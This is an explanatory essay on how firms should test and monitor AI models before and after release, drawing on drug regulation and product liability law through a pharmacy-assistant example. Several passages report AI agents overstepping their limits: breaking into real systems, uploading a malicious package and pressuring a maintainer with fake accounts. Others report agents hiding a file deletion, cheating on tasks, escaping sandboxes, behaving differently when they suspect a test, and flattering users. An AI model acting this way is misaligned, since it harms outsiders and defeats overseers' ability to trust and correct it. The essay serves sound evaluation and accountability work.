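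Randomization lets researchers conclude that a drug works without knowing its mechanism. Patients differ in age, diet, genes and many things that nobody has thought to record. If chance decides who receives the drug, those differences tend to even out between the groups. When the treated group does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely reason. Researchers usually also blind the trial, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received what, so that their expectations do not bias the results. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires comparable groups and measures against bias.

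A drug trial's conclusion applies to patients like those in the trial who take the drug in the same way. By statute, a company has to prove the drug's effect "under the conditions of use prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in its label, as quoted in the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The FDA therefore approves a drug for stated uses.

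The pharmacy chain can use both ideas. It needs a random sample of real customer questions to learn how often the assistant gives a dangerous answer. To learn whether customers are better off with the assistant, it could offer the assistant in a randomly chosen half of its branches and compare dosing errors with those in the other half. Only the second test would show whether customers misread or ignore correct answers.

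According to the FDA's draft, a drug whose mechanism is poorly understood may be less likely to work, so too many of the drugs that meet the usual statistical threshold may be ineffective. Suppose a thousand drugs go to trial, where 90% of working drugs pass and 2.5% of useless ones pass by chance. If half the drugs work, 450 of them pass along with about 12 useless ones, so fewer than 3% of the successes are false. If only a hundred work, 90 pass along with about 22 useless ones, and one success in five is false. Making the threshold ten times as strict would reduce that share to about 2%, provided the trials were large enough to still detect 90% of working drugs.

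Knowledge of the mechanism can also make up for missing trials. Latham & Watkins, in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads the draft as making one good trial plus supporting evidence the default requirement. In some cases, the FDA would accept clear proof that the drug corrects the known cause of a disease, such as a single defective gene, as that supporting evidence. So the FDA does not require a company to know how its drug works, but a company that doesn't know may need more evidence of other kinds. A court could reasonably expect the same of a firm that deploys a model that cannot be inspected.

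### How much a clean record proves

The pharmacy chain is mainly worried about rare failures, and for those the size of the test matters a great deal. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer with probability p, and the chain tries n independent, representative conversations. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so lucky a result would have only a 5% chance:

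(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a chain whose assistant handles a million conversations a year.

| Conversations tested, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Dangerous answers a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
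| 80 | 1 in 27 | 37,500 |
| 400 | 1 in 133 | 7,500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be much lower. If the test turns up one dangerous answer, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. Drug trials have the same limitation. According to the FDA, a Phase 3 study enrolls 300 to 3,000 volunteers, so a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear.

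Whether 3,000 clean conversations are enough depends on what happens after a bad answer. If one dangerous answer in a hundred injures somebody, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means ten injuries a year. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would reduce that to one injury in ten years, but if pharmacists grade every answer at $40 each, the test would cost $12 million instead of $120,000, which is more than the $8 million a year the whole service was worth. The chain can reasonably run a much smaller test because customers and pharmacists catch most errors. A firm whose model can transfer money or delete records without anyone checking doesn't have that protection.

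The rule also assumes independent trials. If the chain words each of a hundred questions thirty ways, it gets 3,000 transcripts, but the thirty versions of a question may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the transcripts amount to only a hundred independent tests, and a failure rate of 3% remains possible.

A representative sample can still include too few people from a small group to reveal much about them. If one conversation in fifty concerns kidney disease, a random sample of 3,000 contains about sixty of them. Even if all sixty answers are safe, the failure rate among kidney patients could still be 5%, or 1,000 dangerous answers a year. The chain should therefore test kidney questions separately, and test many more of them than a random sample would include. Pharmacists know which groups need separate testing, so they can make a test of a given size far more informative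 without knowing anything about the model's weights.

### What the law asks of drug makers

The comparison with drugs often leaves out what happens when a tested and approved drug injures somebody. American courts do not treat the trials as the end of the maker's duty. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit described the general rule that manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge of their product, keep up with scientific discoveries about it, and test it. Before approval, the FDA may refuse a drug under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) if the company has not run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it is safe. Ignorance of the mechanism does not excuse a company from using an available method. By the same reasoning, a developer with a working interpretability tool could not defend leaving it unused by pointing to drugs,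 such as metformin, whose mechanism is not fully understood.

Drug makers have some protection from strict liability. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published an influential summary of tort law, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Comment k to its section 402A covers "unavoidably unsafe products", which nobody can yet make safe but which are useful enough to sell anyway. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. The main example is the early rabies vaccine, which could have terrible side effects but protected people from an almost always fatal disease. The comment also covers some new drugs for which there has not been enough time or experience to be sure they are safe. Courts disagree about whether the protection applies to every prescription drug or must be decided drug by drug.

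Comment k offers no protection against a claim of negligence. An AI developer that persuaded a court to extend the comment to AI would escape strict liability for the model's design, but would still have to show that it had tested the model and warned its customers with reasonable care.

Government approval of a drug also does not prove that its maker took reasonable care. *Wyeth v. Levine*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2009, began when a clinic treating Diana Levine, a professional musician, for a migraine injected the antinausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein. Some of it entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm. An intravenous drip would have almost eliminated the danger. The FDA had approved Phenergan's label, which warned of gangrene but not specifically of the risk of direct injection into a vein. A Vermont jury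 nevertheless found the maker, Wyeth, negligent and awarded $7.4 million.

Wyeth argued that federal approval of the label displaced, or *preempted*, Levine's claim under state law. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a drug's maker is responsible for its label as long as the drug is on the market. Wyeth had learned of a similar amputation in 1967, and Levine's lawyers showed that at least twenty had occurred before hers. An FDA regulation allowed the company to strengthen the warning without waiting for permission. The trial judge had told the jury that it could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but that compliance did not prove the warning adequate. An AI company that has passed only its own tests has little reason to expect better treatment than a drug company that had satisfied a federal agency.

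A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court had reached the opposite result for a medical device. A balloon catheter burst during a patient's heart procedure, and the Court held that the FDA's approval of the catheter barred his state-law claims about its design and label. The results differed because of the statutes, not because the catheter was better tested than Phenergan. In 1976 Congress forbade states to impose requirements on devices that differed from the federal ones or added to them, but it never passed such a clause for prescription drugs. *Riegel* concerned devices that go through the FDA's full premarket approval, which most devices do not. Whether federal law preempts a claim about an AI model will likewise depend on what Congress has enacted.

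Michigan went furthest in treating approval as proof of care. Before 1995, a drug company there could offer its compliance with government standards as evidence. In 1995 the legislature made FDA approval a complete defense, as long as the drug and its label matched what the agency had approved and the company had not obtained approval by fraud or bribery. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Judith H Robards v Joyce E Kaferle MD* (2003), better known as *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham*, people who had taken the diet drugs fen-phen argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally handed its power to a federal agency. The court upheld the statute, reasoning that the FDA made a factual finding for its own purposes and that Michigan's legislature had decided what legal effect that finding would have.

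No other state gave drug makers as broad a defense as Michigan, which repealed it effective February 13, 2024. *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate S.B. 410* (2024), an analysis by Michigan legislative staff, records the arguments. Supporters of repeal pointed out that Michigan men who had grown breasts after taking the antipsychotic Risperdal could not share in a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They also noted that the state's attorney general had lost a suit to recover Medicaid money spent on the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Finally, they argued that lawsuits can reveal dangers the FDA did not know about when it approved a drug. Opponents considered the FDA's process rigorous enough and proposed that approval create a presumption of safety that a plaintiff could rebut. A rebuttable presumption that the maker is not liable survived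 the repeal, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision*.

### Differences that call for more testing

A drug's molecule stays the same for decades once a company has settled on it, but a developer may change the model behind the pharmacy's assistant several times a year. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem with biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological medicines. Epstein and Niazi argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* that the evidence the FDA requires should match the uncertainty that remains. Laboratory tools can compare some biosimilars with the original so closely that another trial in patients would add little, whereas a drug aimed at an untried target needs to be tested in patients.

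Nobody can compare two versions of a model that closely by examining their weights. After an update, the old results are at best a weak guide, and the chain has to test again. At $40 an answer, testing 3,000 new conversations after each of four updates a year would cost $480,000. The chain could reduce this cost by negotiating for advance notice of updates and the right to keep using an older version for a time. Updates make testing more expensive, but each new test supports the same inference as the last.

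Drug companies also have to convince a skeptical agency. The FDA expects them to fix their main analysis before a trial begins, and it examines unfavorable trials as well as favorable ones. Most AI models reach the public without comparable approval, although some medical software needs the FDA's permission. A firm that designs, runs and grades its own tests can choose easy questions or report only its best results. The rule of three still holds for a fair sample, but a court has less reason to believe the sample was fair. The chain can meet much of this objection by fixing the questions and the pass mark in advance, keeping every result and paying outsiders to grade the answers. It could also commission two different tests from separate teams. The FDA notes in its draft that two trials of different design can be more persuasive than repeating one trial exactly, because the same hidden flaw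 is less likely to affect both.

Calling a drug's mechanism unknown can exaggerate how little researchers know about the drug. Researchers did not know metformin's target, but they knew that the kidneys remove it from the body, and its label tells people with severe kidney disease not to take it. Because researchers measure how long a drug stays in the blood and how its effects change with the dose, they can make an informed guess about untested doses and groups of patients. Testers of AI models also have some knowledge, including what the developer trained the model on and what mistakes similar models have made. But a model's answers can change with small changes in wording, so success on one question is weaker evidence about similar questions. Testers should therefore cover more kinds of question and claim less about those they leave out. They can draw statistical conclusions about the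 range they have sampled without knowing the mechanism.

### Differences that a larger test does not cure

A drug trial supports conclusions about a defined use, but many AI models have no defined use. People ask a general-purpose chatbot for recipes, legal advice and help with suicidal thoughts, and no list of uses is complete. Doctors also prescribe approved drugs for purposes that the FDA never reviewed, but the drugs' trials do not establish that they work for those purposes. Similarly, sampling a model's conversations about some uses does not establish that it works for others. Finding no problems in 300,000 conversations about recipes provides almost no evidence about how the model answers questions about drug doses.

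The pharmacy chain can avoid most of this problem by having its assistant refuse everything except dosing questions, and by testing whether it does. The developer that sells the underlying model to thousands of businesses can test common and dangerous uses, but it cannot draw a representative sample of uses that its customers have not yet invented. The drug analogy therefore supports the case for deploying a model for a narrow purpose much better than the case for selling a general one.

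The rule of three assumes that conversations are random draws, so it does not cover hostile users, who search for failures deliberately. Suppose one possible message in ten million makes the assistant drop its restrictions. At a million conversations a year, ordinary customers would stumble on it about once a decade. An attacker who searches for it and finds it can use it every time and post it online the same day. Antibiotics are a partial parallel, since bacteria evolve resistance to them, but bacteria cannot learn a method by reading about it, as attackers can. The best response is to use red-teaming to measure how much skill and time an attacker needs, instead of how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The results can be good evidence of care, though red-teaming is more like a locksmith testing a lock than like a drug trial. It hardly matters for the patient with kidney disease, because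 she was not trying to trick the assistant.

The most serious difference is that language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. A drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not anyone is conducting a trial. Patients and doctors behave differently when they know who is receiving treatment, so researchers blind them. The FDA's draft gives the example of a drug whose obvious effects reveal who has taken it, in a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. Poor blinding like this can make a trial worthless as evidence.

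A bigger test does not help with this, because if the assistant is careful in every conversation that looks like a test, 300,000 clean results measure only how it behaves in tests. The remedy is to make the test indistinguishable from normal use. For a few weeks, the chain could pass real customers' questions to the assistant, hold back its answers, and let pharmacists reply as they always have. Nothing in the conversation would reveal to the assistant that its answers would not be used, and the chain could compare them with the pharmacists'. This works well for an assistant that only answers questions, but when an agent can spend money or change a computer system, the developer has to stop the action or simulate its results, and either may reveal the test.

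## What testing before release can and cannot establish

If the pharmacy patient sues, her lawyer will probably hire an expert to review the chain's test records. The expert will ask which harms the chain considered, how it tested for each, how hard it tried to make the assistant fail, and whether it tested the same assistant that customers used. The expert will also ask what result would have stopped the launch, who did the testing, and what the chain did with the results. There is no agreed checklist for judging the answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is still working out best practice with developers, and according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks.

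### The harms and the tests for them

The chain should have started by listing the ways its assistant could hurt somebody, which its pharmacists could have done in an afternoon. The assistant might overlook a condition that changes the dose (such as kidney disease), confuse two drugs with similar names, or reassure a customer who needs an ambulance. Developers also make such lists. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. But a developer writes its list for everyone who uses the model, so each deployer has to add the dangers of its own trade. The expert would call the chain careless if its list left out kidney disease.

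Each harm then needs a test that could reveal it. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarizes a study of seven chatbots' answers to election questions. The researchers took the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, kept the exact wording, and also asked some of them in Spanish. Of the Spanish answers about voting, 32% were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The pharmacy chain can collect real questions from its branches in the same way, without access to the model's weights. If many of its customers write in Spanish, testing only in English would be careless.

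A deployer can also use tests that other people have run. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

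With only 25 scenarios, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) means little. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios, and any buyer can look it up for free. A company that gave the worst model control of its shared files without checking the results would struggle to argue that it could not have known. The cheating figures are less useful to the pharmacy chain, because an honest model can still get a dose wrong. Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which matters more to a pharmacy whose customers sometimes insist on a larger dose.

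### Pressing until something breaks

A model that answers a polite question correctly may abandon that answer when a customer argues. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported an experiment in which NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York elections. All five declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by claiming the voter was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts four of the five had given lists of candidates to some of NPR's invented voters. A tester who asked each chatbot only once would have seen only refusals.

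Testers need skill as well as persistence. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to make AI models break their rules. Together they succeeded 157,308 times, but only 1,179 people (26%) succeeded even once. A random group of three participants would have had about a 40% chance (0.74³) of finding nothing, and a group of ten about a 5% chance. So if three employees of the pharmacy chain spend an afternoon testing the assistant and find nothing, the chain has learned very little.

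A pharmacy can improve its testing without access to the model's weights by hiring people who have made other models fail and asking its pharmacists to pose as customers who are confused, rushed or determined to get a double dose. Testing only with clear, complete and polite questions would look careless, since pharmacy staff know that many customers do not talk like that.

### Testing the assistant that customers use

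A model's answers depend on its *configuration*, which includes the model version, the deployer's instructions, the connected documents and tools, and the filters around it. Suppose the chain tested its assistant for a month and then told it to keep every answer under fifty words, to fit on a phone. If the shorter answers left out the warning about kidney disease, the tests would not have revealed the omission, because they were run on a configuration that customers never used.

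The election study led to a dispute of this kind. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic told NPR that the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit behind the study replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the developer interface and the website and found them comparable. If the comparison was sound, it answers Anthropic's objection, but the nonprofit did it internally.

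The pharmacy chain reaches its model through a developer interface, so its assistant may lack protections that the developer builds into its own chatbot. It would therefore be careless to type a few dosing questions into that chatbot instead of testing the assistant itself. The chain can run its tests through its own website, record the model version and instructions it used, and change neither before the launch.

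A court also has to ask which configuration of a model produced a test result. AISI tested whether models could leave a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, without setting off an alarm. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, while earlier models did so in under 15%. But AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so a plaintiff who quoted the 45% against a company using the released model would be describing a different system. The figure also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Over all runs, the rate was about 16% (0.36 × 0.45).

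### Deciding what counts as failure

Before it tests anything, the chain should decide what result would stop the launch. It can derive a pass mark from the figures in the earlier example. An injury costs $200,000, and one dangerous answer in a hundred leads to an injury, so each dangerous answer costs $2,000 on average. A conversation with the assistant is worth $8. The assistant should therefore stay away from any class of questions on which its rate of dangerous answers exceeds

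8 ÷ 2,000 = 0.004, or one in 250

By the rule of three, the chain would need to test about 750 kidney questions without getting a dangerous answer to be reasonably confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below the limit of one in 250. Grading them at $40 each would cost $30,000. If the average injury costs $4 million, the limit drops to one in 5,000, and the chain would need to test 15,000 questions, which would cost $600,000. The kidney conversations are worth only $160,000 a year, so in that case the chain would do better to leave them to its pharmacists.

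Without a pass mark, the chain can persuade itself that almost any result is acceptable. If six of 400 answers are dangerous and the advertising starts on Monday, the chain will see six as a small number, but a jury that later learns about those answers is likely to disagree.

Testers must also be free to report a failure. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed the terms on which the evaluator METR had examined part of Anthropic's account of its own risks. Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Disclosing such terms helps, but someone who reads only published reviews cannot know whether a company has vetoed others. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described broader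 access for METR's investigation of those incidents, including permission for employees to share confidential information.

The chain would look careless if the person grading the assistant's answers were the manager whose bonus depends on the launch. It could instead pay outside pharmacists a fixed fee to grade them, mix in answers written by human pharmacists, and send the report to someone with the authority to delay the launch.

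Test results also have to be able to change what the firm does, including whether it releases the model. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" when it released Claude Mythos 5.1. The new rating alone would not count for much in court. The company's new tests and monitors for the behavior would count for more, because they could prevent another incident.

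Instead of canceling its assistant, the chain can stop it from answering some kinds of questions, rewrite its instructions or rent another model. After any repair it should test again with new questions, because the repair may correct only the answers that exposed the fault. Six correct answers to the same six questions would not show whether the assistant still gets similar ones wrong.

### What a passed test leaves open

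A firm can do all of this and still miss a serious fault. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, and judged the model's behavior roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, the company built a simulated hacking exercise that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 4.8 did so in 39% of its runs. Anthropic cautions that an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Even so, two models that looked alike before release behaved very differently in a situation nobody had tested.

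Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that could not be solved within the rules. Now that Anthropic has published its account, other developers would have less excuse for leaving such an exercise out of their own tests.

A model may also pass a test because it found the answers. NIST, the US government's standards agency, uses the term *solution contamination* when an agent solves a test with information it would not have in the setting the test imitates. If the chain's assistant can search the web, and the chain copied its questions from a pharmacy exam with published answers, a perfect score may show only that the assistant is good at searching. Writing new questions and keeping them private reduces the problem. Somebody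 also has to read at least a sample of the transcripts. When AISI used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests, it treated the results as lower bounds because the monitor could miss cases.

### When a model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure does not show that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently.

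cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, therefore separates awareness from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same way whether or not a test seems to be going on. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring this. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how clearly the model's internals linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice. The link was clear enough to reach the company's threshold in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is a good one, because without such an estimate a court cannot tell how far to discount a passed test.

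In the worst case, only the conversations in which the model did not suspect a test count as evidence. If the pharmacy assistant gave 3,000 safe answers but suspected a test in 96% of those conversations, only 120 count. By the rule of three, the failure rate could then be as high as one in 40, rather than one in 1,000.

The chain is probably in a much better position than that. A double dose for a kidney patient is usually a mistake, and detecting a test does not give a model the knowledge to get the dose right. A model might also suspect that ordinary use is a test, in which case it would behave similarly in both. Test awareness matters most when a model can behave well but sometimes does not, as when an agent can either do a task properly or cheat.

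Suspecting that a situation is fake can make a model behave worse as well as better. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the model believed that the situation was fake in some way in every run where it took severely harmful actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to dismiss such results as play-acting. In simulated versions of an incident at AISI, Mythos 5 frequently attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would do real harm. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failed test therefore usually deserves more weight than a passed one. If a company explained away a failure because the model knew it was in a test, then released the model and the same thing happened to a customer,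 the company would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

Testers remove clues that a scenario is a test, such as messages from supposed humans that read as if a language model wrote them. They also change the evidence a model sees and observe how it behaves. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript of its most serious incident and added clearer signs that the network was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Developers can also search a model's internals for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so.

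The chain cannot do that, but it can ask each of several hundred questions twice, once as a neatly written exam question and once as a misspelled message from a worried customer. If the assistant makes dangerous errors in 1% of the neat versions and 4% of the messy ones, the chain should plan for 4%. It can do so without knowing whether the assistant responds differently to questions that look like a test or just handles misspellings badly.

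These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that testing before release is necessary, but argues that firms should control models mainly by releasing them in stages and monitoring them in use. This is sound advice for a firm whose model can do serious damage. The pharmacy chain could introduce its assistant in five branches before expanding to five hundred, which would limit the harm from anything its tests had missed.

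### Tests that harm outsiders

Testing an agent that can act on other computers is more dangerous than testing a dosage assistant, which endangers nobody as long as the assistant's answers stay with the testers. The four incidents Anthropic described in September 2026 all happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They were running without the safeguards of released versions, which is standard in such tests.

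In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and deleted records there.

A firm owes reasonable care to outsiders whom it foreseeably puts at risk when it tests a model, just as when it releases one. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Checking this takes a minute, by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment, so a court applying the Hand formula would want to know why neither company had done it. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were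 allowed to attack, and adding a list would have taken almost no effort.

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Since the institute had chosen to take this risk, a negligence claim would depend on whether it could have learned as much in a safer way.

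AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had tightened its controls on internet access, set up live monitoring of test runs and reconsidered how it designs tests. For the tests in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI used language models to simulate the whole environment, so no action could reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated software developers, and it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

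Full simulation protects outsiders but makes testing somewhat less realistic, though most deployers can avoid much of that loss of realism. If the pharmacy chain wanted an agent to reorder medicines, it could test the agent on a copy of its ordering system, with realistic orders from invented patients and no connection to any supplier.

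## The duty to keep watching after release

Suppose the assistant has passed its tests, done well in five branches and gone live in five hundred, but confuses two drugs with similar names in one conversation out of 50,000. A test of 3,000 conversations had only about a 6% chance of including such a mistake, but a year of a million conversations will include about twenty. Ordinary use exposes errors that an affordable test would probably miss, and the chain has the transcripts to look for them.

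The law treats the chain as knowing only what a reasonable amount of reading the transcripts would have revealed, which is called constructive knowledge. Paying pharmacists to read every conversation, at $40 each, would cost $40 million a year, five times what the service is worth. But when a customer complains that the assistant mixed up two drugs, somebody can search the logs for both names in an afternoon. From then on, a court will treat the chain as knowing what that search would have found. The chain can use each report to decide where to look next, so it should know more in its second year than it did at launch.

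### Warnings after a sale

American courts developed the law on post-sale warnings in cases where the maker no longer had the product. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the company had learned that the power brakes on some of its 1953 Buicks could fail. It arranged for dealers to repair the cars that came in, but it did not tell the owners. One owner whose brakes had failed took his car to a dealer, where a mechanic forgot about the brakes and drove into a colleague. The Michigan Supreme Court held that General Motors should have warned owners promptly once it learned of a hidden defect that endangered life.

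Most states now recognize some duty to warn after a sale. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law requires a warning when four conditions hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people at risk and can assume that they are unaware of it.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
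- The risk is great enough to justify the cost of the warning.

The highest courts of Iowa and Massachusetts have adopted this version. Illinois courts generally impose no duty to warn of a danger the maker first discovers after the product has left its control. A duty to repair or recall is even rarer. Under the restatement, a seller is liable over a recall only if the government ordered it or the seller started it voluntarily, and the seller then carried it out carelessly.

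The pharmacy chain meets these conditions more easily than a carmaker does. If it links its logs to prescription accounts, it can find every customer who received a dangerous answer and phone them that day. The developer likewise knows which businesses rent its model. The reasoning behind the Illinois rule hardly applies to either company, because the model never leaves the developer's servers and the chain decides every day whether to keep the assistant running. A patient could therefore argue that continuing to run it was ordinary negligence, without relying on a special post-sale duty. That duty matters more for a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot repair the copies and may not know who has them, so it can do little more than publish a warning.

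### Side effects that appear after approval

Drug companies have to keep watching for side effects after a drug is approved. Under federal regulations, a company must tell the FDA within fifteen days when it learns of a serious side effect that is not on the drug's label, even if it doubts that the drug was responsible. Doctors and patients can report side effects voluntarily.

The painkiller bromfenac, sold as Duract, shows why a product needs watching after release. The FDA approved it in July 1997 for use over ten days or less, and no patient in the trials had suffered serious liver injury. Some doctors and patients kept using it for longer, and reports of liver failure followed. In February 1998 the company and the FDA strengthened the warning on the label. The reports continued, and in June the company withdrew the drug, by then linked to four deaths and eight liver transplants. Nearly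 all the patients had taken it for more than ten days. The trial results were right about the approved use, but people kept taking the drug for longer even after the warning was strengthened.

A handful of reports of liver failure stand out because it is rare. Reports are much worse at revealing an increase in something common. Thousands of people who took Vioxx would have had heart attacks anyway, so no individual case could show that the drug was dangerous. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after a randomized trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo.

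The pharmacy chain has the same problem. A kidney patient who takes a double dose and ends up in hospital may well complain. But if the assistant recommends slightly too much of a sedative to older customers, a few more of them will fall at home, and nobody will connect the falls with the assistant's advice. The chain can find that error only by checking answers that nobody has complained about, or by comparing customers who use the assistant with those who don't.

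### What monitoring consists of

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT for signs of planned violence. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag conversations and accounts. Trained reviewers read the flagged material in context and decide whether to dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. A smaller number of cases receive a deeper investigation based on structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal a ban.

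A pharmacy would look for wrong doses instead of threats, but it needs similar stages. After testing and repair, about 500 of the chain's million yearly conversations still contain a dangerous answer. Pharmacists who read 10,000 conversations at random would find about five of them. Suppose instead that a classifier flags suspicious conversations, catching 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The pharmacists would then read about 10,400 conversations, for roughly the same money, and could find as many as 400 dangerous answers. The classifier is far better for finding patients who need a phone call, but it cannot reveal the kinds of error it overlooks, so the chain should also read a small random sample.

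Customers and branch staff need an easy way to report a bad answer, and somebody has to read the reports. For each confirmed error, the chain should record the question, the answer, the model version, the instructions the model had at the time and what the chain did about the problem. It needs the version number to tell whether an update caused the error.

The chain also needs a rule for suspending the service, preferably written before anything goes wrong. Suppose parents ask 1,000 questions a week about children's doses, and pharmacists read a random hundred of the answers. At the earlier example's pass mark of one dangerous answer in 250, the sample would contain 0.4 dangerous answers on average. Chance alone would produce at least one in about a third of weeks, at least two in about 6%, and three or more in less than 1%. So the chain might read several hundred more answers if it finds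 two dangerous ones in a week, and stop answering questions about children if it finds three. An assistant exactly at the pass mark would trigger that suspension only about once in two and a half years.

### Prompt repair

Carmakers have to find the owners of a faulty car, persuade them to visit a dealer, and pay for parts and labor. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once. Htin argues that the low cost of updating a model justifies expecting faster repairs, and would treat failure to patch a known vulnerability as negligence, much like a carmaker's failure to issue a recall. The argument is sound under the Hand formula, because the burden of precaution (B) has fallen while the probability of harm (P) and its severity (L) have not.

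But a repair can be hard to get right even when it is easy to send out. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model flatter its users. A rushed fix for children's doses could likewise introduce errors for adults. Htin suggests borrowing from the FDA's predetermined change control plans, in which a maker of medical software describes the changes it expects to make and how it will validate them. The chain could prepare its test questions and choose its graders before it needs them.

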